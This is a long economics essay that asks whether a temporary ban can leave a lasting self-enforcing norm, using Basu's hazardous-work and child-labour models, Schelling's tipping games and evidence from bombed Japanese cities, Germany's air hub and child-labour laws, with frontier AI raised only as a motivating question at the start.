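# Can a temporary rule leave a lasting industry norm? Multiple equilibria, benign intervention and frontier AI

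## When one rule, imposed once, could be enough

A temporary rule is a legal restriction that a government later lifts or allows to expire. Its effects can last when people's choices depend heavily on what everyone else is choosing, because after a few years of restriction nobody may want to give up the new behavior. In other cases, the old practice would usually be expected to return once the penalty is gone. A temporary rule could therefore matter in any industry where each firm would take more care if it could count on its rivals to do the same. Whether the developers of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) form such an industry is a harder question, and answering it requires some basic game theory.

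The economist Kaushik Basu (2003), in *Global Labor Standards and Local Freedoms*, compared a ban on parking with a ban on hazardous work. A city that forbids parking on a busy road has to keep fining people for as long as it wants the road clear. But under conditions that Basu spelled out, a state could ban hazardous work for a while and then revoke the ban, and workers would stay in the safe jobs by choice. Basu and Van (1998), in *The Economics of Child Labor*, had already made this argument about children's work. They called this kind of law a benign intervention. It moves people to a stable pattern of behaviour that was available all along, and afterwards it constrains nobody. Basu later applied the idea to working hours. In a talk that The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported, he described developing economies that could settle into either long hours at low wages or shorter hours at higher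 wages, and said temporary legislation could move them from the first to the second.

Basu was generally skeptical of bans. Most economists accept what he called the principle of free contract: if two adults willingly strike a bargain that harms no third party, the state should leave them alone. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay seems to have struck such a bargain. One can defend a ban by arguing that workers misjudge the danger or that somebody forces them into the job, and sometimes one of these is true. The argument that models hazardous work as a game requires neither claim, because workers who understand the danger and choose freely can still end up with an outcome they would all rather avoid.

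### Hazardous work as a game

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no actor gains by changing its conduct while the others keep theirs. A situation has multiple equilibria when the same actors, with the same payoffs and technology, could settle into more than one such pattern.

In Basu's game each worker chooses between safe work (S) and hazardous work (H), and hazardous work presumably pays a higher wage. Write π(H, S) for the payoff to a worker who does hazardous work while everybody else does safe work; the first letter stands for the worker's own choice and the second for everyone else's. The payoffs are net, so they already count both the pleasure of the income and the cost of the danger. Basu then makes three assumptions:

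1. π(H, H) > π(S, H). If everybody else does hazardous work, a worker does better by doing it too.
2. π(S, S) > π(H, S). If everybody else works safely, a worker does better by working safely.
3. π(S, S) > π(H, H). Everybody is better off when all work safely than when all do hazardous work.

By the first inequality, all-hazardous is an equilibrium. By the second, so is all-safe.

Every worker can prefer hazardous work even though all of them would be happier if everyone worked safely, because wages depend on what most workers choose. When nearly everyone accepts hazardous work, capital sits in hazardous firms and few employers compete for people who want safety. The safe wage is then low enough that the extra pay for danger is worth the risk. If nearly everyone works safely instead, capital has moved into safe firms, the safe wage is higher, and the extra pay no longer makes up for the risk.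 One worker's choice doesn't move wages, so no worker can bring about this change alone, and each is right to choose hazardous work while the others do. A temporary ban moves all of them at once, and after it is lifted, each will choose safe work at the new wages.

This story adds detail to Basu's sketch. He assumed that wages depend on what others do, and supposed that capital and labour would move between the two sectors after a ban. He also said that making a case for restricting hazardous work would first require a full model of it, like the one he and Van had built for child labour.

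The first inequality explains why people are stuck, and the second alone makes the new outcome last. The third only makes the move welcome, and it may not hold. If all-safe were the worse of the two equilibria, a temporary ban could leave everyone stuck there just as firmly. Basu pointed out that the third inequality cannot hold for everyone in a fully competitive market. By a standard theorem of welfare economics, every equilibrium in such a market is Pareto optimal, which means that no change could help one person without hurting another, so the move to all-safe must make somebody worse off. Basu's other version of the game allows for this. Poor people prefer all-safe and rich people prefer all-hazardous, but both groups satisfy the first two inequalities, so both patterns are still equilibria. A temporary ban then makes rich people worse off, but all-safe still lasts without further enforcement.

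### A numerical example

Basu left open what a worker gains when only some of the others work safely. This case matters for a temporary rule because few rules move everyone at once. Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) had already offered a simple way to analyze it. Schelling considered either-or choices in which everyone faces the same payoffs, which depend only on the number of people choosing each option. He drew the payoff to each choice as a line that rises or falls with that number.

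Suppose there are many competing firms, and each can be safe or risky. Let x be the share of the other firms that are safe, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A safe firm earns 6x and a risky firm earns 3 + x. The numbers are invented for illustration. A firm that is careful alone bears the cost and gets nothing for it, but firms do well when all of them are careful. A risky firm earns 3 plus a small benefit from the care that others take. The last column of the table changes one number, as explained below.

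| Share of other firms that are safe (x) | Safe pays 6x | Risky pays 3 + x | Risky pays 3 + 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

In the second and third columns, if no other firm is safe, a firm gets 3 by being risky and 0 by being safe, so it is an equilibrium for every firm to be risky and earn 3. If every other firm is safe, a firm gets 6 by being safe and 4 by being risky, so it is also an equilibrium for every firm to be safe and earn 6. All three of Basu's inequalities hold: 3 > 0, 6 > 4 and 6 > 3.

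The lines cross where 6x = 3 + x, which gives x = 0.6. This is the tipping threshold. When more than this share of the other firms behave safely, safe conduct is a firm's best choice. At exactly 0.6 both choices yield 3.6, but an industry is unlikely to stay there, because a few more safe firms would make safety the better choice for everybody, and a few more risky ones would make risk the better choice. Schelling used the word "hump" for the obstacle facing an industry where every firm starts out risky, since no firm has a motive to switch unless enough others switch to pass the threshold.

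Now suppose a government bans risky conduct completely, and every firm complies. Each earns 6. The government then lifts the ban. A firm that thinks of going back compares the 6 it is earning with the 4 it would get as the only risky firm, and stays where it is. So does every other firm. The payoffs are exactly what they were before the ban, and yet conduct has changed for good, because each firm now faces careful rivals where it used to face careless ones. (The example takes for granted that each firm expects the others to stay safe, which in practice may be asking a lot.)

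Game theorists call a situation with this structure a coordination game, and this variety a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone. As the essay *The Stag Hunt* explains, each hunter's best choice depends on the other's, so he goes for the stag if he trusts his partner and settles for the hare if he doubts him. The practice that survives the ban in the numerical example is a self-enforcing norm, meaning that each actor prefers to follow it, without legal penalties, as long as enough others do. *The Evolution of Social Norms* similarly defines a social norm as a practice that everyone follows, expects others to follow, and wants to follow given that expectation. Calling a practice a norm does not imply that it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* points out that many norms are inefficient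 and even widely unpopular, and in the example all-risky is just as self-enforcing as all-safe.

Firms might also reach the better equilibrium without a law. Where people make a choice once and for all, Schelling thought it could be enough for everyone to expect everyone else to choose well, and talking might achieve that. Where a bad choice is already established, he thought an organised switch would be necessary, as when a country changes the side of the road on which it drives. An agreement among only some firms can benefit its members and still be unstable. In the example, if 55 per cent of the firms agree to be safe, each of them earns about 3.3, more than the 3 they all earned before. But the firms outside earn about 3.55, so each member would gain by leaving, and the group needs something to hold it together. With more than 60 per cent, the agreement would hold on its own and the remaining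 firms would want to join.

### The same ban in a prisoner's dilemma

The last column of the table changes one number, so that the payoff from risky conduct is 3 + 4x. A risky firm now gains a good deal from its rivals' care, perhaps because their caution keeps customers trusting the whole industry or leaves more of the market to whoever moves fastest. Each firm still gets 3 when all are risky and 6 when all are safe. But a firm whose rivals are all safe gets 7 by being risky, and the risky payoff is higher in every row of the table.

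This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by taking risks whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all were safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks the payoffs from highest to lowest: exploiting a cooperative partner, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being the only one to cooperate. In the changed example, these payoffs are 7, 6, 3 and 0. Basu's first and third inequalities still hold, but the second fails, so the second equilibrium disappears.

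With these payoffs, the same complete ban has no lasting effect. While it lasts, every firm is safe and earns 6, so an observer would see no difference from the earlier case. When the government lifts the ban, each firm can earn 7 by going back to risky conduct. The reward shrinks as more firms go back, but risky conduct remains the better choice at every step, so the industry returns to where it started, with every firm earning 3. If every other firm is safe, a penalty of a little more than 1 is enough to keep a firm safe, but the penalty would have to stay in place for as long as anyone wanted that result.

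The two cases differ only in how much a risky firm gains from other firms' care. If b measures that gain and the risky payoff is 3 + bx, the threshold is 3/(6 − b). It is 0.6 when b = 1, 0.75 when b = 2, and about 0.86 when b = 2.5. At b = 3 it reaches 1, and beyond that no share of safe firms makes safety the better choice. When b = 4, for example, the formula gives 1.5, or 150% of firms. Schelling described the many-person prisoner's dilemma in nearly these terms, as a game with two equilibria cut short, "without enough people to carry themselves over the hump". He did not think the dilemma was very special. For large groups, he thought it more important to distinguish improvements that are "self-enforcing once arrived at" from those that need coercion, enforceable contracts or some other standing arrangement.

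It can be hard to tell from outside which side of that division a case falls on. Schelling began his paper with ice hockey, where players at the time went without helmets. One player had told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. According to a column on Schelling in the Taipei Times (2005), players who vote in secret almost always favour such a rule. That fits a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well. Many players believed that a helmet slowed them down. If so, a player without one keeps his advantage however many opponents wear them, and the rule has to stay. Others feared ridicule, which fades once everyone wears a helmet, so the league might one day drop the rule and see no change. (Ridicule could still return, because nobody thinks a player timid for wearing what his league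 requires, and repeal would make the helmet a personal choice again.) In both versions of the numerical example, the firms would vote unanimously for a ban, because it raises their earnings from 3 to 6. Wide support for a rule, even from the people it would bind, is therefore poor evidence that the rule could be temporary.

### Existence, reach and persistence

The case for a temporary rule thus depends on three questions, and a good answer to one does not supply the others.

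- **Does a second equilibrium exist?** With a risky payoff of 3 + 4x it does not, and the most thorough ban imaginable would only postpone the return to risky conduct.
- **Can a rule reach it?** With a risky payoff of 3 + x the second equilibrium exists, but a rule that binds only half the firms leaves x at about 0.5, short of the threshold. The unbound firms have no reason to follow, and the bound ones will go back as soon as they may.
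- **Does the outcome hold after the rule ends?** All-safe pays 6 against 4 for a firm that is sure of its rivals. A firm that suspects more than two in five of them will go back to risky conduct does better to go back as well, so much depends on what firms expect of one another on the day the rule lapses, and on which equilibrium is the safer bet when they are unsure (game theorists call this risk dominance).

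## The benign-intervention argument in Basu and Van's model of child labour

In his game of hazardous work, Basu assumes that safe wages rise once most people refuse dangerous jobs. In the earlier model of child labour, Basu and Van derived the rise in wages from supply and demand. This makes it possible to calculate when a second equilibrium exists and how a ban affects the families it is meant to help.

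Basu and Van were writing while American politicians debated a bill to ban imports made with child labour. Supporters of such laws tended to blame greedy employers and selfish parents. Basu and Van thought the criticism of employers might be fair, but argued that where many children work, parents send them out because the family could not otherwise get by. Even in very poor countries, better-off families seldom send their children to work, and Claudia Goldin's study of nineteenth-century Philadelphia census data had found that children were less likely to work the more their fathers earned. If parents act out of need, a ban seems cruel because it takes income from desperate families. Basu and Van use their model to show when this worry is justified.

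### When a family sends its child to work

Basu and Van's model rests on two assumptions, which they called axioms. The luxury axiom is that a family sends its children to work only if its income from sources other than child labour is very low. A child's free time is a luxury because poor families cannot afford it and richer ones choose to have it. The substitution axiom is that adults can do the work that children do, so firms can replace one with the other.

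In the simplest version, every family has one adult and one child, who consume equal amounts. The adult works at any wage, and the child works either full time or not at all. Let s be the least that one person can live on, so the family needs 2s. The child works if the adult's wage is below 2s and stays at home otherwise. Above 2s, no extra income would persuade the parents to send the child to work.

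Firms care only about how much labour they get for their money. Suppose a child does half as much work as an adult. Firms will hire only children if a child's wage is less than half an adult's, and only adults if it is more than half. So when both are working, a child earns half as much as an adult. Each additional unit of labour adds less to a firm's output than the one before, so firms will hire more labour only at a lower wage. Working children therefore push down the wages of adults, including their own parents.

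### Two equilibria in one labour market

Take an economy with 100 adults and 100 children, in which a child is worth half an adult and a family needs 2s = 8. Let the adult wage be 20 − 0.1L, where L is the total amount of labour in adult-equivalents. (The numbers are again invented.)

If all the children stay at home, L is 100 and the adult wage is 10. That is more than the 8 a family needs, so no parent wants to send a child to work, and this is an equilibrium. If all the children work, they add 50 units of labour, so L is 150 and the adult wage is 5. That is less than 8, so every parent wants the child to work, and this is also an equilibrium. The child earns 2.5, which brings the family's income to 7.5, less than one adult would earn if all the children stayed at home.

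As with hazardous work, no family can escape this alone. Parents who kept their child at home would lose 2.5 and barely raise the adult wage. By sending their children to work, the families drive down one another's wages, and they need their children's earnings because wages are low.

The adult wage is 5 + 5x, where x is the share of children at home, so it reaches 8 at the tipping threshold of x = 0.6. (That this matches the threshold for the safe and risky firms is a coincidence.) With more than 60 children at home, the remaining parents can afford to withdraw theirs, and with fewer than 60, the others have to send theirs back. In *Child Labor*, Basu (1999) drew the more realistic case in which families differ in the wage at which they withdraw their children. As wages rise, one family after another does so, and over that range the supply of labour shrinks. The supply curve can then cross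 the demand curve three times, and the middle crossing is unstable.

Both equilibria exist when the adult wage is below 2s if all the children work and at least 2s if none do. In the example, 2s is 8, and the wage is 5 if all the children work and 10 if none do. Basu and Van pointed out that the two axioms make this possible but don't guarantee it. In a very productive economy, wages are high enough that no child works. In a very unproductive one, they are so low that each child would work even if the others didn't. Basu and Van thought Britain arguably had only the child-labour equilibrium in the early nineteenth century, both equilibria by the middle of the century, and only the better one by the start of the twentieth. If so, a ban could have made a lasting difference mainly in the middle period.

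### The ban and its premises

Suppose the government in the example bans all child labour. L falls to 100 and the adult wage rises to 10. If the government later revokes the ban, parents can live on the adult's wage and keep their children at home. Basu and Van call such a ban a benign intervention, one that "ceases to constrain anybody's behavior simply by virtue of being there". A law can meet their definition without ever being repealed, as long as repealing it would change nothing.

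Parents in this model don't have to trust one another the way the safe firms have to trust their rivals to stay careful. Each parent only has to look at the adult wage. As long as it is 10, each family has enough reason to keep its child at home.

With its background conditions spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Parents send their children to work only when the family's other income is very low.
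2. Adults can do the work that children do.
3. Working families receive little or none of the firms' profits.
4. The adult wage is less than a family needs when all the children work, and at least as much as it needs when none do.
5. At the start, the children are working.
6. The ban takes all of them out of work and lasts until adult wages have risen.
7. When the government lifts the ban, the demand for labour, the families' needs and the parents' preferences are the same as before.

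It follows that parents will keep their children at home after the ban ends. The first four premises show that there are two equilibria. The next two show that the ban moves families from one to the other, and the last shows that they stay there. Basu and Van built the third premise into their model by having the firms' owners consume all the profits, but they did not list it among their axioms.

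The sixth premise requires a total ban because Basu and Van showed that a ban that applies only to some employers can leave every child working for lower pay. The seventh premise is that no one's values change. Basu and Van knew of Albert Hirschman's suggestion that a ban might change what parents think is right, but they wanted to see how far they could take the argument without it.

### Lasting effects and higher incomes are different things

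The fourth premise is the most likely to fail in a very poor country. Suppose a family needs 2s = 12 to live on and the adult wage is 12 − 0.02L. With all the children working, the adult wage is 9 and family income is 13.5. If the children all stay at home, the adult wage is 10, which is less than 12. Parents would still want their children to work, so the only equilibrium is the one with child labour. A ban raises the adult wage by 1 but costs each family a child's wage of 4.5, so family income falls from 13.5 to 10, below what the family needs. When the government lifts the ban, the children go back to work and the adult wage falls to 9 again.

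Here the ban hurts families and does not last, while in the earlier example it lasted without hurting them. The middle rows of the table show that one result can occur without the other.

| Family needs (2s) | Adult wage | Family income before the ban | Family income during the ban | After the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 − 0.1L | 7.5 | 10 | Children stay at home |
| 12 | 20 − 0.1L | 7.5 | 10 | Children return to work |
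| 8 | 11.5 − 0.03L | 10.5 | 8.5 | Children stay at home |
| 12 | 12 − 0.02L | 13.5 | 10 | Children return to work |

In the second row, the ban raises family income by a third, but it would have to be permanent because 10 is still less than the 12 a family needs. Basu and Van found that even where child labour is the only equilibrium, as it is here, a ban can leave families better or worse off, depending on how strongly wages respond.

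The third row is stranger, because the ban lowers family income and yet its effect lasts. Basu argued that the families are still better off. At an adult wage of 8.5, a family could send its child to work as well and earn 12.75. It chooses not to, so it must prefer 8.5 with the child at home to 12.75 with the child at work. It must also prefer 12.75 to the 10.5 it used to earn with the child at work, so it prefers its new situation to the old one. This argument measures the family's welfare by the parents' own choices, an assumption that Basu and Van made openly. Since the effect can last even when incomes fall, a government couldn't tell whether it was safe to lift a ban by checking whether family incomes had gone up.

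### Why employers lose

Every working family prefers the equilibrium without child labour, but Basu and Van noted that both equilibria are Pareto efficient. When one more child goes to work, wages fall a little, and employers save what the other families lose. This transfers money without wasting any, so moving to the better equilibrium would make employers worse off.

In the first example, if firms pay a wage equal to what the last unit of labour produces, total output is 20L − 0.05L². When all the children work, output is 1,875, of which families receive 750 and employers keep 1,125. When the children stay at home, output is 1,500, of which families receive 1,000 and employers keep 500. Families therefore gain 250 in income, as well as their children's time, and employers lose 625.

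Employers therefore have good reason to fight a ban on child labour, whereas every firm in the earlier example would have voted for the ban on risky conduct. They have much less reason to campaign for repeal once the ban has raised parents' earnings to 10, because in the simple model parents who earn that much won't send their children to work at any wage.

The division of profits also affects whether there are two equilibria. Swinnerton and Rogers (1999), in *The Economics of Child Labor: Comment*, asked what would happen if working families owned shares in the firms. Suppose the 100 families in the example shared the 1,125 of profit equally. Each would receive 11.25 on top of an adult wage of 5, far more than the 8 it needs, so no child would work and the bad equilibrium would disappear. Not all families would need a share, because if 60 withdrew their children from work, the adult wage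 would reach 8 and the rest could withdraw theirs too. Swinnerton and Rogers proved more generally that if the economy is productive enough to have an equilibrium without child labour, no family that receives an equal share of the profits will send its children to work in any equilibrium.

They concluded that child labour in such an economy is a problem of distribution. It also seems to follow that temporary payments to families could work instead of a temporary rule. If the payments were large enough, families could withdraw their children, adult wages would rise to 10, and the payments could then stop.

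### How plausible the assumptions are

Basu regarded the luxury axiom as the contestable part of the model. His survey of the evidence describes a test by Ranjan Ray, who used household surveys and found that families below the poverty line were more likely to send their children to work in Peru but not in Pakistan. Basu replied that this did not really test the axiom, since parents might withdraw their children at some income other than the official poverty line. That is a fair reply, but it makes the axiom harder to refute. Alaka Basu found a different problem in slums outside New Delhi. When women's wages rose, mothers often took jobs outside the home and pulled their daughters out of school to do the housework, so higher adult wages led to more work for girls.

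The substitution axiom seems better supported. Deborah Levison and her colleagues measured hourly output in India's carpet industry and found no task for which children were essential, despite the common claim that carpet-weaving needs their nimble fingers.

The model also needs adult wages to rise when children stop working. Basu acknowledged an exception that Avinash Dixit had raised. In a small country open to trade, world prices may fix the wage. Adults would then earn the same after children stopped working, and the second equilibrium would disappear, at least in the short run. The exception is awkward because the American bill was aimed at countries' export industries. A more technical worry was that Basu and Van had looked mainly at the labour market and not at the whole economy. Basu's *A Note on Multiple General Equilibria with Child Labour* showed that the result also holds in a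 formal general equilibrium model.

### Softer preferences and schooling

In *Can a ban on child labour be self-enforcing* (2024), Alessandro Cigno, an economist at the University of Florence, described two other assumptions as rather extreme. One is that children cannot raise their future earnings by going to school. The other is that, once a family has enough to live on, no amount of extra consumption can make up for even a little child labour. Under this second assumption, parents will turn down any work that firms offer their children after a ban ends.

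It matters a good deal whether parents are really so strict. Basu and Van also set out a more general version, in which a child can work part of the time and parents weigh extra consumption against the child's free time. If c is consumption per person and e is the share of the time that the child works, a family with enough to live on maximises (c − s)(1 − e). In this version of the first example, with s still equal to 4 and parent and child still consuming the same amount, parents want the child to work 30 per cent of the time at an adult wage of 10. When all families do this, L rises to 115 and the adult wage falls to 8.5, at which point parents want the child to work 44 per cent of the time. This goes on until every child works full time and the adult wage is back at 5.

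The families' needs and firms' demand for labour are unchanged, but the effects of the ban no longer last. Two equilibria can still exist with these preferences, as Basu and Van showed, but wages have to respond more strongly. For both full-time child labour and no child labour to be equilibria in this version of the example, the adult wage would have to at least triple when the children stopped working, but it only doubles.

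Cigno's main addition was schooling. In his model, school improves a child's chance of later earning a skilled wage, but it costs the family both fees and the child's lost earnings. Parents cannot borrow against the child's future earnings or insure against the risk that schooling won't lead to a skilled wage. In the case he analysed, there are again two equilibria. In one, wages are low and children work full time. In the other, wages are higher and children divide their time between work and school.

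Both equilibria include some child labour. A government could cap children's working hours at the level of the better equilibrium and later remove the cap, and families would keep to those hours. (Cigno called this a partial ban, but it limits every child's hours, unlike a ban that binds only some employers.) A total ban would not be self-enforcing, because parents would want their children to do some work as soon as the law allowed it. So a temporary rule can still have a permanent effect, as in Basu and Van's model, but only if the outcome it imposes is an equilibrium. A stricter rule may do more good while in force, but some child work would return after repeal.

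Cigno also found that a ban alone would not be efficient, because parents who can't borrow or insure would still invest too little in schooling. He described a coordination problem as well, drawn from earlier work by Sylvain Dessy and Stéphane Pallage. Firms don't invest in skilled production because few workers are skilled, and parents don't invest in skills because few firms reward them. Announcing a ban well in advance might solve the coordination problem, but it would not improve parents' access to credit or reduce their exposure to risk.

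Cigno proposed that the government borrow abroad, pay parents enough to cover school fees and the child's lost earnings, and repay the loan by taxing the children who became skilled. This would end child labour efficiently if full-time schooling is worth its cost and the government can see how children spend their time. Cigno described a ban with this support as self-enforcing, but it seems unlikely to be benign in Basu and Van's sense. The tax takes away everything a worker gains from being skilled, so parents no longer have a financial reason to choose school, and Cigno relied on the ban to keep children there. The subsidy and the tax would presumably also have to continue for each new generation.

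Governments cannot see most of the work children do on family farms or at home. Cigno found that this can make a total ban on paid child labour self-enforcing after all. Once adult wages are higher, parents may prefer to divide their children's time between school and work for the family, and so not send them back to paid jobs when the ban ends. In his model the children work less in total than before, but they still work, so an official who counted only children in paid jobs would wrongly conclude that child labour had ended for good.

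## How anyone could know that a second stable outcome exists

Basu and Van's fourth premise concerns the wage that adults would earn if no children worked, which nobody has observed in a country where children work. Suppose officials in such a country record an adult wage of 5, a child's wage of 2.5 and a family income of 7.5, when a family needs 8. These are the figures from the first child-labour example, in which a ban would raise the adult wage to 10. They could also come from a small trading country where world prices hold the adult wage at 5 whether or not children work. A ban there would cut family income to 5, and the children would go back to work as soon as it ended. The two countries have identical records of wages, employment and family income, but only the first has a second equilibrium.

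When economists suspect multiple equilibria, they have the same difficulty, because they can observe only the equilibrium that people are in, as Davis and Weinstein (2004) pointed out in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*. If behaviour changes over time, the cause may be a shift to another equilibrium or an unmeasured change in technology or tastes. Comparisons between places are ambiguous too. In his lecture on labour standards, Basu described a chart comparing nineteenth-century Britain with the countries of 1992. Nearly half the children aged 10 to 14 worked in the poorest countries of 1992, and almost none did where income per head was above $20,000. Britain in 1800, 1840 and 1870 had more child labour than the modern countries that were about as rich. Two possible equilibria at the same income could produce this gap. But Basu suggested that Britain may have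 had social norms more tolerant of child labour, or that modern technology has less use for children, and either would explain the gap without a second equilibrium.

### What a temporary shock can reveal

Better evidence would come from an event that pushes people into a new pattern of behaviour and then ends. If the payoffs return to what they were and people keep to the new pattern, that pattern was probably an equilibrium all along. But if the payoffs have changed permanently, the new pattern may be the only equilibrium of a different game.

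The event also has to be big enough to carry the industry past the tipping threshold, which is 0.6 in the base example. If a shock made only half of the firms safe, they would go back to being risky whether or not a second equilibrium existed, so researchers could not tell the two cases apart. Davis and Weinstein therefore looked for shocks that were large, clearly temporary and exogenous (from outside the system under study), which researchers rarely find.

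### Bombed cities

Some of the best candidates come from war. Firms and workers often gain from being near one another, so a city might be large mainly because it was already large. If so, a big enough blow could leave it permanently smaller. Davis and Weinstein tested this idea in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, using population figures for 303 Japanese cities to study the effects of Allied bombing in the Second World War. The bombers attacked 66 cities, destroyed almost half of the buildings in them and killed about 300,000 people. Which cities suffered most depended partly on luck. Nagasaki was bombed on 9 August 1945 only because cloud hid Kokura, the intended target.

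Davis and Weinstein compared the part of each city's growth between 1940 and 1947 that bombing explained with the city's growth afterwards. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the losses were permanent, and −1 would mean that the city fully recovered. They estimated −1.048 for the period to 1960. After controlling for each city's prewar growth rate, they estimated −0.759 by 1960 and −1.027 by 1965. The typical city was therefore back on its old growth path within twenty years. Government money for rebuilding seems to have contributed little to the recovery.

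Most of the people who left these cities were refugees, so the cities may have recovered just because those people went home. Hiroshima is stronger evidence, because the bomb killed about a fifth of its residents rather than displacing them. The city still returned to its earlier growth trend, though more slowly than other cities.

A city could recover its size and still end up with different industries. In their 2004 paper, Davis and Weinstein tested for this in eight manufacturing industries across 114 cities. If there is only one equilibrium, a city should regain whatever share of an industry it lost in the war. If there are several, a city that lost more than some critical amount should settle at a new, lower level. The data fit a single equilibrium better, and cities tended to recover even the particular industries they had before. Davis and Weinstein took this as a strong caution against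 expecting small, temporary interventions to change a region's economy permanently.

Their test assumed that the critical loss was the same percentage for every city and industry. If it varied a lot, a few permanent shifts could be hard to spot. They also noted that a model can allow several equilibria in some conditions and only one in others, so each setting has to be examined separately, and evidence from Japanese cities can't settle whether child labour has more than one stable outcome.

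Another possibility is that the bombing never pushed the cities past a threshold, because people still expected them to recover. *History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2007) notes that roads, surviving buildings and property rights may have given people an obvious place to rebuild. People choose where to live and invest based on what they expect to happen, so a shopkeeper who expects her customers to return has good reason to return herself.

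### Germany's air hub

Redding and his co-authors studied a shock that lasted long enough to change expectations. Before the war, Berlin had the busiest airport in Germany. Division then left West Berlin about 200 kilometres inside East German territory for four decades, and in 1980s polls fewer than one West German in ten expected to live to see reunification. Reunification in 1990 removed most of Berlin's disadvantage.

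| Share of passengers | 1937 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 30.8% | 8.4% |
| Frankfurt | 9.5% | 36.5% |

(The 1937 shares are for the whole of Germany and the 1988 shares for West Germany.) After reunification the hub stayed in Frankfurt. By 2002 Berlin's share was falling slightly, and Frankfurt's had risen a little. There was no sign of the hub returning to Berlin, though twelve years is a fairly short time, since some of the Japanese cities needed longer to recover.

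Redding and colleagues explained the move with a model in which an airline must pay a large cost, H, to create a hub, and cannot get the money back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hub is worth 10 in Berlin and 9 in Frankfurt, and H is 4. An airline that starts in Berlin has no reason to move. If division lowers Berlin's value to 4, Frankfurt is ahead by 5, which is more than H, so the hub moves. When reunification raises Berlin's value to 10 again, Berlin is ahead by only 1, which is less than H, so the hub stays in Frankfurt. This would count as a shift between two stable locations even if Berlin recovered only partly, as long as it recovered enough that a hub that had started there would have stayed.

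Redding and colleagues spent much of the paper trying to show that Berlin did recover that far. In each of the other western European countries they examined, the busiest airport in 1937 was still the busiest in 2002, and it was in the largest city. Germany was the exception on both counts. Frankfurt was no better placed than Berlin for reaching the rest of the world, and fewer passengers started their journeys within 50 kilometres of its airport than of Berlin's (4.55 million against 5.07 million in 2002). Frankfurt was ahead because people changed planes there. Redding and colleagues also estimated that a difference of 2.5 million passengers a year would be worth about €0.86 billion in the long run, while new terminals in Berlin with at most a third of the capacity needed would cost around €2 billion.

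This is good evidence that a temporary shock can have a permanent effect, but weaker evidence for the mechanism behind benign intervention. In the airport model, one airline chooses the hub and stays because it has already paid to build there. Families in the child-labour model have made no such investment, and they stay in the better equilibrium because of what other families do. Airlines also depend on one another to some extent, since a connection to a hub is more profitable when many other flights go there, but the model's comparison of costs does not rely on this.

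### Britain's factory laws

Child labour has no shock as clean as either of these. Basu and Van conjectured that both equilibria existed in nineteenth-century Britain only for a period in the middle. To see what this would look like in the historical record, suppose the economy in the first child-labour example grows. The adult wage is A − 0.1L, where A was 20 in that example and now rises with productivity. A family needs a wage of 8. If all the children work, the wage is A − 15, so the bad equilibrium lasts until A reaches 23. If none work, the wage is A − 10, so the good equilibrium becomes possible once A reaches 18.

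Both stable outcomes exist while A is between 18 and 23. If A grows by 2 per cent a year, it takes about twelve years to cross that range. An effective ban at the start of that period would end child labour about twelve years before growth would have ended it anyway. A historian looking back would see that child labour fell as the country grew richer, and that the country passed a law against it during the same period.

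That is roughly what the British record looks like, but one would expect the same if there had only ever been one equilibrium. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2024), a post on an economics blog, quotes the historians Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge, who found that the number of working children peaked in the 1830s, while the first enforceable law came in 1847. DBx saw this as a typical pattern in which people grow richer, come to dislike an old practice and change it themselves. Clark Nardinelli concluded that the Factory Acts, which set minimum ages and maximum hours for children in textile mills, at most sped up a change that was already happening, as mills replaced children with women and machines.

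The growing example predicts that a ban will only speed things up, so this does not refute the case for a ban, though some people think it does. But new machinery also lowers the demand for children's work, which is a lasting change in payoffs and could have ended child labour without any shift between equilibria.

The timing of the laws is also weak evidence, because laws have causes too. In *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation*, Doepke and Zilibotti (2005) modelled workers who want a ban because children compete with them for jobs, unless their own children bring in much of the family's income. When new technology rewards skill, parents have fewer children, and support for a ban can grow. So a fall in child labour around the time of a law may have the same cause as the law.

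### State laws in America

Between 1880 and 1930, the share of American children aged 10 to 13 who worked fell from about 16 per cent to 3 per cent. By 1910, 43 states had set limits on children's ages and hours, mainly in manufacturing. In *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, Moehling (1999) compared 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds before and after states set a minimum age of 14 for factory work, and made the same comparison in states without such a limit. She concluded that the laws explained very little of the decline.

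Basu answered that the states had not enforced the laws. Some evidence supports this. Sonja Fagernäs found less underage work in states that also required births to be registered, which made it harder to lie about a child's age. Marco Manacorda found that the laws reduced underage work between 1910 and 1920. If most employers ignored a law, its effects can't show whether families would have kept their children at home at a higher adult wage.

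Comparing children just below and just above a legal age can also miss a shift to a better equilibrium. In Basu and Van's model, a successful ban raises adult wages, including those of 14-year-olds' parents. If a law moved a whole state into the better equilibrium, the 14-year-olds would stop working along with the 13-year-olds, and comparing the two groups would show no effect. The method is good for measuring a rule's direct effect on the children it covers, but badly suited to measuring the effect that matters most for a temporary ban, an effect that should reach every family in the labour market.

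### India's ban and Bolivia's lower working age

India's 1986 law banned the employment of children under 14 in some kinds of work. *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, by Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, uses national employment surveys from 1983, 1987 and 1993 to compare children under 14 with slightly older ones, before and after the law. Children under 14 became more likely to work relative to the older group, and children's wages fell relative to adults'.

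They then looked at siblings. If the ban lowers what a child under 14 can earn, the family may send another child to work to make up the loss. In their summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they reported that children aged 10 to 13 with a sibling under 14 became 0.8 percentage points more likely to work than those whose sibling was over 14, or about 5.6 per cent of the rate before the ban. Most of the increase came from poorer families. Children aged 6 to 9 were less likely to be in school, household spending did not rise, and families ended up with slightly fewer assets.

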